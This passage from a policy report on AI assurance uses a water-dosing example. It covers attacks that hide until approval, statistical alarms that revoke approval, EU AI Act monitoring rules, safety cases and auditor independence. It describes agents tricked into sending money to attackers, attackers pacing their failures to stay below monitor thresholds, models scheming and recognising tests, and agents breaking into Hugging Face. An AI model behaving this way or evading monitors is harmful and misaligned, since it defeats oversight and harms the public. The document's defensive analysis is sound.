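Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates how much harm such an attacker could do. Suppose a compromised system behaves exactly like a sound one until it is approved. The assessors see the same evidence in both cases, so they will approve the compromised system as often as they approve sound ones. If nobody inspects the system afterwards and nobody can revoke the approval, the attacker can cause failures for as long as the approval lasts. On average, the number of extra failures can be at least

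H(v − p)(1 − γ)

The approval allows H uninspected uses. A use fails with probability v during the attack and p without it. The assessors may reject at most a share γ of sound systems, so they approve at least 1 − γ of them. Extra failures are those beyond what the same system would have had without the attack.

For the waterworks' first day after approval, H = 1,000 proposals and p = 0.01. If an attack makes half the proposals hazardous (v = 0.5) and the assessors reject 5% of sound systems (γ = 0.05), the result is 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or about 466 additional hazardous proposals. The approval process cannot rule out this much harm, but the figure is not a forecast because it doesn't account for how likely an attack is.

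The result holds only if everything the assessors can observe before approval, not just the failure rate, follows the same statistical pattern as in an untouched system. The attacker must also know when approval has happened, which is realistic because approvals are rarely secret, and must still have access afterwards. The result also requires that the approval cannot be revoked and that later uses are not inspected. Leaving no trace is difficult, so assessors who examine the network and the software are more likely to notice something than assessors who only count failures.

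A stricter entry test lowers the bound only if it also rejects more sound systems. If the waterworks extended its trial from a month to eight years, the sound system and the compromised one would still produce the same evidence, and both would pass. The longer trial would keep out systems that are simply bad and support a stronger claim about the failure rate during the trial, but it would leave the bound unchanged. Rejecting half of the sound systems would lower the bound to 245. Rejecting all of them would lower it to zero, but then nobody could use the system.

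An expiry date reduces the number of proposals an approval covers, but not by enough. Even a one-month approval covers 30,000 proposals, which allows about 14,000 extra hazardous ones. A gate that checks every action does more, because it limits what an attack can achieve. Removing the attacker's access also works if someone knows the attacker has it. Otherwise, someone has to keep monitoring the system and be able to stop it.

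Singh tested whether such attacks are feasible using simulated banking tasks for AI agents from AgentDojo. All 48 assessments ended in approval. Each system then did the same four tasks twice, once under attack and once without. The systems violated a security goal, for example by sending money to the attacker, in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 without. One further task without an attack timed out. Singh has not released the code or the detailed records, so other researchers can't yet check these results.

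### A running alarm

Singh proposes continuing to count failures after approval and revoking the approval when there are too many to blame on chance. The regulator first sets a reference rate, the highest failure rate it will tolerate, such as 5%. The alarm uses a score that starts at 1. After each use of the system, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a higher, suspected failure rate divided by its probability at the reference rate.

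For an alarm tuned to a suspected failure rate of 50%, each failure multiplies the score by 10 (50/5) and each success multiplies it by about 0.53 (50/95). The system loses its approval when the score reaches 20. If the chance of failure never exceeds 5% on any use, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however long the alarm runs. An ordinary statistical test lacks this guarantee, so someone who repeats one every day will eventually get a false alarm.

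However, an alarm tuned to one failure rate can miss others. Suppose the system fails 20% of the time, four times the tolerated rate. In a typical run of five uses, one failure and four successes multiply the score by 10 × 0.53⁴, or about 0.77. The score therefore tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound unless several failures cluster early. The same is true of any steady failure rate below about 22%.

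A mixture alarm avoids this by keeping a score for each of many suspected failure rates and averaging the scores. Each failure multiplies the score tuned to 20% by 4, and each success multiplies it by about 0.84, so if a system fails on every fifth use, this score doubles every five uses. The scores tuned to very different rates may shrink towards zero, but they can't go below it, so the growing scores eventually push the average past 20, which triggers the alarm. With the 24 evenly spaced rates that Singh used in the trials, this would happen at the 35th use.

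Singh also proves a limit on the damage, which holds even if the attacker can see the score. Over H uses, the number of failures above the reference rate is at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1

Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, p₀ is the reference rate, and ε = (1 − p₀)/4p₀. For the waterworks' first day, with α and p₀ both at 5%, the limit is about 87. The alarm also allows about 40 extra failures because the reference rate of 5% is higher than the system's normal rate of 1%. The total is at most about 127, compared with 490 for an approved system without an alarm.

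The first part of the limit grows roughly with the square root of H, but the tolerated part grows in proportion to H. Over ten days, the tolerated part would make up 400 of the limit's total of about 690. A regulator should therefore set the reference rate as close to the system's normal rate as it can without causing too many false alarms.

### Results of the simulated trials

Singh tested the alarms on the same kind of banking tasks, in 48 matched sets of 24. The attacker was an AI model that had access to the alarm's rule and current score.

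| | No alarm | Alarm tuned to 50% | Mixture alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 38 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Average violations per run | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |
| Average tasks carried out, of 24 | 24.00 | 16.69 | 12.21 |

Neither alarm sounded in 48 runs without an attack. But those runs contained no violations, so the scores could only fall. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in a system that sometimes fails without an attack. The proof is better evidence for such a system.

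A more skilful attacker would have done more damage. Singh calculates that over 24 tasks, the best possible strategy would average 5.62 violations against the mixture alarm and 5.92 against the one tuned to 50%, which is nearly equal. The difference grows with time. For 100 uses with a reference rate of 22.5%, the calculated worst-case excess was about 14 failures with a mixture alarm and 35 with an alarm tuned to 88%.

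### The cost of stopping

The mixture alarm prevented about 8 violations per run, but it also left almost half the work undone. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, completing 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6 violations instead of 12. So most of the improvement came from doing less work, and the rest came from the attacker holding back to avoid the alarm.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what replaces the system. A bank can postpone a transfer, but a waterworks has to switch to its fallback, and poor manual dosing could make the water more dangerous. Someone who only wants to disrupt the plant could also trigger the alarm on purpose.

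Singh's limit assumes that the stop is permanent. A waterworks would probably want the system back after a repair, but it should first require fresh evidence that the repair worked. Nor should it reset the score to 1 after every minor update, because each reset gives an attacker a new allowance of failures. Resetting the score every 100 uses would raise the limit over 1,000 uses from 87 failures to about 260.

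The alarm also depends on trustworthy records of what happened. If an attacker can alter the readings that determine whether a dose was hazardous, the score will stay low while people fall ill. The waterworks could instead use laboratory samples and store the results where nobody on the dosing network can change them, but the alarm would then take longer to stop an attack. The mixture alarm stopped attacked runs after 11.4 tasks on average. If the laboratory checked a random one in 20 doses, getting that many results would take about 230 doses, or five and a half hours, plus the time to analyse the samples.

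In some fields there may be no outcomes to count. A company that rejects a good job applicant rarely learns of its mistake. It would have to pay people to review a random sample of decisions, and an alarm based on those reviews could be no more reliable than the reviewers' judgement.

An alarm that counts harmful events can go off only after some harm has happened. In a replay of recorded attacks lasting four tasks each, the mixture alarm reduced violations only from 2.00 to 1.56 per run. Singh concludes that short deployments need access limits and verified checks during operation in addition to statistical monitoring.

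The waterworks can get an earlier warning by counting hazardous proposals instead of hazardous doses. With a reference rate of 2%, a jump from 1% to 50% hazardous proposals would very probably trigger a mixture alarm within ten proposals, or about a quarter of an hour. If the gate still blocked 95% of hazardous proposals, the chance that any had passed by then would be less than one in four. The alarm would also respond to a failed update or an unusual flood, because it reacts to excess hazardous proposals whatever their cause.

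### Monitoring and incident reports in EU law

Approval can be revoked under the EU AI Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must give the company at most 15 working days to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 82 also lets authorities demand changes to a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous. These powers are useful only if someone notices the problem, and Articles 72 and 73 are meant to make that happen.

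Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still complies. They must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to set a template for these plans in an implementing act by February 2026. The amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires only guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. This deadline is three months before the main duties for Annex III systems begin.

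The article does not require a reference rate, an alarm threshold or a rule for stopping the system. A provider could arguably comply by reviewing its data once a year. If a fault began the day after one review, the waterworks' model would make about 365,000 proposals before the next review.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health and, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives providers up to 15 days to report after they or the deployer become aware of an incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take measures. Incident reports are therefore too slow to serve as the alarm, since in an ordinary case 22 days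 could pass, during which the waterworks' model would make 22,000 proposals. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, and the waterworks must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

The rules on incident reporting also exclude the most useful warnings, because an incident counts only if it leads to harm. A provider need not report a hundred hazardous doses that operators caught in time. The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of an incident, which gives companies a reason not to look for them.

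Other frameworks should copy the rule in Article 73 that a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining the dosing model the morning after an accident could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The rule should still allow the provider to switch to the fallback, since that leaves the model unchanged.

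It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The 2026 amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists them as applying since then to AI in certain regulated products. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and the Act does not cover most systems sold before those rules begin unless their design changes significantly. A supplier could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

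### Planning changes in advance

If every update needed a new approval, providers would put off repairs. Both the EU and the United States therefore let them plan some changes in advance. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the legal requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

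The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for medical devices, set out in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan covers the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA authorises these changes as part of the original application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. It includes a flowchart for deciding this (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

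A plan for the dosing system might allow the supplier to retrain the model every month on the plant's own logs. Each new version would have to use the same sensors, stay within the same dose limits and pass a fixed set of tests for storms and snowmelt. The supplier would also have to keep the previous version ready to restore. The plan would not cover adding a new sensor.

An advantage of the American procedure is that a regulator reads the plan before the changes happen. In the EU, the supplier of the dosing system would assess its own plan, because the Act lets providers of AI for critical infrastructure carry out their own conformity assessments. The system would therefore have no outside certificate that could expire or be withdrawn. However, the FDA's recommendations are not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency as saying that guidance documents "do not establish legally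 enforceable responsibilities".

Planned changes can still add up to a system the regulator would not have approved. If each monthly version is allowed a failure rate 1% higher than the last, the rate could be almost 13% higher after a year. The plan should therefore compare every new version with the one the regulator originally approved. Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, so the supplier should report every version it tested, including those it rejected.

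A change plan covers only changes that the provider makes. Drift and attacks happen without a new version, so a system with an approved plan needs monitoring that raises an alarm during operation as much as any other system does.

### Changes that should require fresh evidence

A rule should list the changes that make existing evidence out of date and state which evidence the provider has to renew. For the waterworks, the list could look like this:

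| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model weights, including from retraining | Failure-rate trials, adversarial tests and any proofs about the model |
| New code, limits or settings in the gate or fallback | Proof of the gate, tests of the fallback, and a search for ways around the gate |
| New sensor, data source, software tool or network connection | Threat model, adversarial tests, and a search for ways around the gate |
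| New site, or river conditions outside the stated range | Trials in the new conditions |
| New screen, shift pattern or workload for operators | Trials with planted errors |
| Newly discovered attack on a similar system | Adversarial tests that include the attack and variations on it |
| Alarm or serious incident | All evidence that the cause puts in doubt, before the system returns to use |

If a change falls within an approved plan, the tests in the plan should be enough. The provider should also log every other change, including those it considers harmless, and record its reasons so that an inspector can challenge them. Urgent security patches should be allowed before testing is finished, because a known vulnerability may be more dangerous than an untested patch. The waterworks could install the patch at once, restrict the model to a narrower range of doses, and finish the tests within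 a few days.

Some evidence goes out of date even if nobody changes anything. A fallback that nobody has used for two years needs a new drill, because valves may have seized and the people who knew the procedure may have left.

The rule should also require the provider and the waterworks to agree in advance on the score at which the system loses its approval, who shuts it down, and what replaces it. Revocation can be partial, like California's freeway ban on Waymo. If the dosing system's failures all happened during storms, the waterworks could keep using it in calm weather.

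## How should the evidence be combined into one safety argument?

When the dosing system's supplier applies for approval, it may have results from failure-rate trials, a proof about the gate, reports from hired attackers, and records of how many planted errors operators caught. An inspector still has to work out whether this evidence, taken together, supports a single statement about the town's water. An assurance case sets out that reasoning in writing, and engineers call it a safety case when the statement is about safety.

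The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors of British nuclear sites, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results or operating records. An argument explains why those facts are enough to establish a claim and which assumptions this depends on.

A short case for the waterworks might start with this claim: until the next software version, while the river stays within its stated range and nobody tampers with the plant, an average of no more than 100 hazardous doses a year will reach the mains. (A real town would set a far lower limit, but this one suits the example's invented figures.) Four further claims support it:

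| Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most ten hazardous proposals a day on average | Trials in every season, checked by the laboratory | Storms push the average above ten |
| The gate stops at least 95% of them | Proof that the gate enforces its limits, and trials showing how many hazardous doses break those limits | The trials left out doses that are too low |
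| The operator stops at least 60% of those the gate admits | Trials with planted errors | The planted errors were easier to spot than the ones the gate admits |
| No dose reaches the pump without passing both | A search for ways around them | The pump obeys a maintenance laptop |

The argument is a multiplication. Ten proposals a day, times 5%, times 40%, leaves 0.2 hazardous doses a day, or 73 a year.

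Writing the case out shows that it needs a fifth claim, backed by evidence, that no more than about one replacement dose in 800 is hazardous. Someone has to replace every dose that the gate or the operator rejects, and together they reject nearly 22,000 a year, even if the gate never rejects a harmless one. The limit of 100 leaves room for only 27 hazardous replacements a year.

Safety engineers call the findings in the last column defeaters. A defeater can undermine a claim, the evidence for it or the reasoning between them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence at higher altitude, which would defeat the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind.

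Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the evidence for each of the five claims comes from a method that is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 25%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the supplier would need 99% confidence in each claim.

### Misses that coincide

The multiplication assumes that the operator catches 60% of the proposals that get past the gate. Suppose the gate fails because a dirty sensor reports clear water during a flood. The operator's screen shows the same reading, so the operator approves whatever the gate approved. All 0.5 hazardous doses a day that pass the gate, or 183 a year, then reach the mains, and the main claim is false.

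Testing the operator on hazardous proposals in general would not reveal this problem. An operator who misses everything the gate misses could still catch six of the other 9.5 hazardous proposals a day and score 60% overall. The planted errors therefore have to resemble those the gate admits. Such a trial could also show that operators are especially good at catching the gate's mistakes, perhaps because they can see the brown river from the window. Fewer than 0.2 doses a day would then get through.

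A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all of them. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If β is a tenth, the shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009³, which is negligible. All three safeguards therefore fail together about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent.

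In this model, separating the safeguards also reduces risk more than improving each one. Separating them enough to cut β from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the risk to about one in 10,000, while halving the failure rate of all three would reduce it to one in 2,000. Adding a fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause would leave the risk at about one in a thousand.

β is hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 10% would take about 30 failures of the gate, none of which also misled the operator. Collecting that many would take two months. Showing that β is below 1% would take 20 months, and a safeguard that rarely fails would provide almost no data. The model is also crude, because a real cause may disable two safeguards but not the third. Engineers therefore rely mainly on designs that keep safeguards separate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a nuclear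 plant to have five levels of defence that are as independent of one another as practicable.

### Why attackers look for shared causes

An attacker needs three successful attacks to defeat three independent safeguards, but only one if all three depend on the same thing. Attackers therefore have good reason to look for shared dependencies. A value of β from maintenance records does not include this risk because it covers only accidental causes.

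At the waterworks, the cloudiness sensor is an obvious target for an attacker because the gate, the operator's screen and the alarm may all use it. The supplier's remote maintenance account could be an even more valuable target if it can update both the model and the gate. The definition of a hazardous dose is a less obvious shared cause of failure. If the same chemist wrote the gate's limits, the answers for the simulated trials and the operators' training material, one mistake could affect all three, and the tests would give consistent but wrong results.

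Attackers can also target the evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a possible route to harm. For example, someone who can edit the waterworks' test logs could make a weak gate look strong.

The supplier can expose most of these problems by taking each thing that the attacker in the threat model could control and crossing out every safeguard and piece of evidence that depends on it. If everything depends on the maintenance account, for example, the safety case supports no claim about an attacker who has that account. A separately supplied instrument, on a network that the account can't reach, might then be a better purchase than a more accurate model.

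### From Windscale to the Nimrod

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries followed after their own disasters. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. High-rise housing was the most recent, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

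These industries were moving to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how it will meet that goal. This suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can rewrite detailed rules. It also means the company that wants permission writes the argument for granting it.

In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to write, had cost more than £400,000 and was "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

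The judge who led the inquiry later gave more detail in a speech (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had helped to write it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials accepted it during a PowerPoint session. It did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that killed the crew. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

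The inquiry concluded that the Nimrod safety case became a paperwork exercise because of a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", having flown for 30 years (Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety". Military safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier. Safety cases are still too long in some industries. Offshore ones are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*.

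Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, and the inquiry concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. That conclusion is reasonable for one aircraft, but it does not show that safety cases generally prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, acknowledge critics' point that there is no robust evidence of its effectiveness, and say that industries adopt it because it seems sensible. A regulator should therefore give no credit for the mere existence of a safety case, because its value lies in what it lets a sceptical reader check.

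### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have borrowed the method. Their cases mostly use three kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In a safeguard argument, the developer claims that the model might try, but that monitoring and other controls would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause harm even though it could.

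All three arguments could apply at the waterworks. If the pump is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, the supplier has an inability argument against overdosing that holds no matter who controls the model. The gate supports a safeguard argument, and the model's record in trials supports a trustworthiness argument, which is the weakest of the three against an attacker.

Inability arguments are less durable for frontier models, because developers keep making them more capable. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The developer identifies ways someone could use the model to cause harm, designs test tasks to represent them, and argues from the model's failures on those tasks. OpenAI could hardly make that argument about its agents after they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

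The alternatives also have weaknesses. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates sixteen building-block arguments on whether developers could use them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. One of the best-rated arguments relies on models reasoning in text that people can read. That argument looks weaker now that researchers have found models recognising tests without mentioning it.

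Google DeepMind published an inability case on scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. It then presented test results as evidence that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

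Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months looking for weaknesses in this case (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, but found that it had not defined "severe harm". They also used real accidents to challenge the premise about stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a single bad update caused the CrowdStrike failure. These accidents suggest that a model with the right access might do great damage without much stealth.

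The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. The stealth tests were also less independent than their number suggested because several had the same blind spot, which is another case of common cause, here in the evidence. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and a research purpose would excuse some of the gaps.

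### Hazards before tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most work on frontier safety cases takes the term from safety engineering but neglects much of the method. Safety engineers usually begin by listing hazards, the potential sources of harm. They try to eliminate each hazard through design, reduce the risk of those that remain, and record what risk is left and who accepted it. This work starts before the system is built and continues until it is retired. Frontier safety cases instead concentrate on tests of a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence for its safety.

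Feakins and colleagues also object to limiting safety cases to catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A model that pursues the wrong goal is hazardous even if it causes less harm than that. They also found a published safety case that cited evidence for its claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" but gave no argument connecting the two.

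For a product with a definite use, this criticism is convincing and fairly easy to act on. The waterworks and its supplier would need only a few weeks to list most of the ways dosing can harm people. Hazards are harder to list for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Adelard also considers hazard analysis very difficult for AI, and Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods will run into difficulties. A frontier developer's list of hazards will therefore be incomplete, but it would still show readers which harms the case covers and which it leaves out.

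The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument from the University of York is meant to connect the model to its surroundings. It has four parts, covering ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models. For the waterworks, the ethical part would cover who bears the risk and who saves money, and the system part would cover the gate, the fallback and the operator. The dosing model and any language model that reads maintenance reports would each need their own argument. This approach suits product regulation better than a safety case for the model alone, because the same language model might be harmless in an office but dangerous in a waterworks.

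Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for problems that AI safety cases often face, such as frequent updates and the lack of known right answers. One template is for arguing that a system is no riskier than whatever it replaces. The waterworks could use it to claim that the model orders hazardous doses no more often than the plant's chemist did, provided someone had measured the chemist's record. Templates save time and make cases easier to compare, but they also make it easy to fill in every box without thinking, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases.

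### Arguing against the case

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt worries that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason less well about whether it is. The problem is worse if the company would release the model anyway, because the document then serves only to make the company look good. Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports that collect evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff.

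One objection to a risk report is that it shifts the burden of proof. If the developer no longer has to show that its system is safe, a lack of evidence favours going ahead rather than stopping. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers but expects them to respond with bad safety cases, and suggests that they might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. This seems the best arrangement for high-risk systems, provided that a failed case prevents approval.

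Renaming safety cases would probably achieve little on its own. Haddon-Cave recommended calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety, but the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. Assigning someone to refute the case is more promising. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the case's conclusion. Their work took about four person-months. A frontier developer can spare that much effort, but a waterworks would need a smaller review.

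A search for defeaters can also be a formality. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that finding no problems is informative only if there is evidence that the search was reliable, for example that the searchers were capable and had an incentive to find problems. Their independence and access matter too.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card that lists who found it and how, which version and conditions it applies to, how serious it is, what the developer did about it and what risk remains. The cards also keep challenges that the developer rejected, so that a later reviewer can disagree. They have tried the cards on only two systems, but an auditor would need this information to check that a developer had not omitted an inconvenient objection.

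AI makes paper safety easier to produce, because a language model can write a fluent 400-page case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen in new situations, challenge it and revise it. They have designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not tried them on real decision-makers. An inspector could still ask the waterworks' manager a simple question, such as what the gate would do if the sensor showed clear water during a flood, and a manager who can't answer should not sign the case.

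### What a rule should require of the argument

A rule should require a short top-level document that states the main claim, with its number, operating domain, threat model and period. Each supporting claim should link to its evidence and to an argument explaining how the evidence supports it. The summary should include the most serious weaknesses, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests. People who operate and maintain the system should help write the safety case, and the provider should be responsible for it even if consultants or an AI system drafted parts.

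The provider should list everything that two or more safeguards share, including sensors, networks, suppliers, staff and assumptions. It should then report the combined risk twice, once assuming that the safeguards fail independently and once assuming that their failures overlap as much as possible. For the waterworks, the figures are 73 and 183 hazardous doses a year, before counting any from replacements. The regulator should use the higher figure unless the provider has evidence for a lower one, such as trials that test the operator on mistakes the gate actually made. For attacks, the provider should count only the safeguards that remain after the attacker in the threat model has taken control of everything within reach.

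Someone who didn't write the safety case should look for defeaters, and the provider should keep a record of all of them, including those it rejected. An unresolved defeater that could reverse the main claim should block approval. For lesser ones, a named person should accept the remaining risk in writing, with reasons. But if the authority has set a limit of 100 hazardous doses a year and the case shows only that there will be at most 183, nobody at the provider should be able to accept the difference on the town's behalf.

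## Who should check the evidence, and with what access?

Someone has to look for flaws in a safety case before anyone relies on it. At the waterworks, that person could work for the supplier, for an auditing firm that the supplier pays, or for a public authority. The supplier's engineers know the dosing system best and can test it whenever they like, but their employer could lose the sale if the results are bad. An auditing firm can notice problems that the engineers overlook, but it hopes the supplier will hire it again next year. Officials don't depend on the supplier's fees, though they may understand the model less well than the engineers or auditors do, and they may answer to a minister who wants the plant running.

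### What EU providers may assess themselves

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the dosing system's supplier carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outsider has to see the technical documentation before the sale. The supplier checks its quality system, examines the technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation.

The same rule covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The eighth is biometrics, such as face recognition. Biometrics providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Most of the standards are unfinished, so if the duties applied today,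 these providers would need a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. AI in products such as medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body.

This division does not match how severe the harm could be, since a wrong dose could poison a town. The Act's recitals justify it by certifiers' limited experience outside product safety and describe it as a first phase. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering whether notified bodies have the capacity. These limits are a fair reason to start slowly, but they don't make a supplier's declaration of its own compliance stronger evidence.

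Self-assessment can still work. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the EU's existing product rules, under which manufacturers declare that their products comply. They must test against harmonised standards, keep detailed documentation and accept legal responsibility, while authorities make spot checks and can order recalls. But the dosing system's supplier would have no finished standard for robustness to test against, so its declaration would depend mostly on its own reading of the law.

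### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid the private firm that audited its pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for randomly chosen plants. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds such evaluations, the experiment covered 473 plants and moved 233 of them to the new system.

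In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' checks. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The reform also led plants to cut their emissions.

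Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is strong evidence that the package worked, but it can't show which part mattered most. A regulator that copied the central fund but left out the repeat checks might improve honesty much less.

The repeat checks also relied on a quantity that a second team could measure. A water authority could likewise send samples to another laboratory to check doses, but it would struggle to recheck a claim that a language model contains no backdoor. Gujarat's auditors could find out the truth but had a reason not to report it, whereas even an honest AI auditor may be unable to find it out.

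EU providers that need a notified body can choose which one to hire, and they pay it themselves. Notified bodies must meet independence rules, and national authorities supervise them, so they may well do better than Gujarat's auditors did. But they have the same commercial reason to please the client.

*Frontier AI Auditing* considers funding audits through insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry levy. It recommends none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work. The paper argues for private auditors over government ones, and several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, which is a possible conflict of interest.

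A common safeguard in finance is to limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that comes from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked only for six leading companies and earned the same from each would get almost 17% of its income from each.

### Delegation and the 737 MAX

Public authorities can fail too. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, whose employees acted as the agency's representatives. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself.

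The House Transportation Committee (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of Boeing employees in such roles said they felt "undue pressure" from management to decide in the company's interest. AirInsight reports that the committee's investigators also found several cases in which these representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA.

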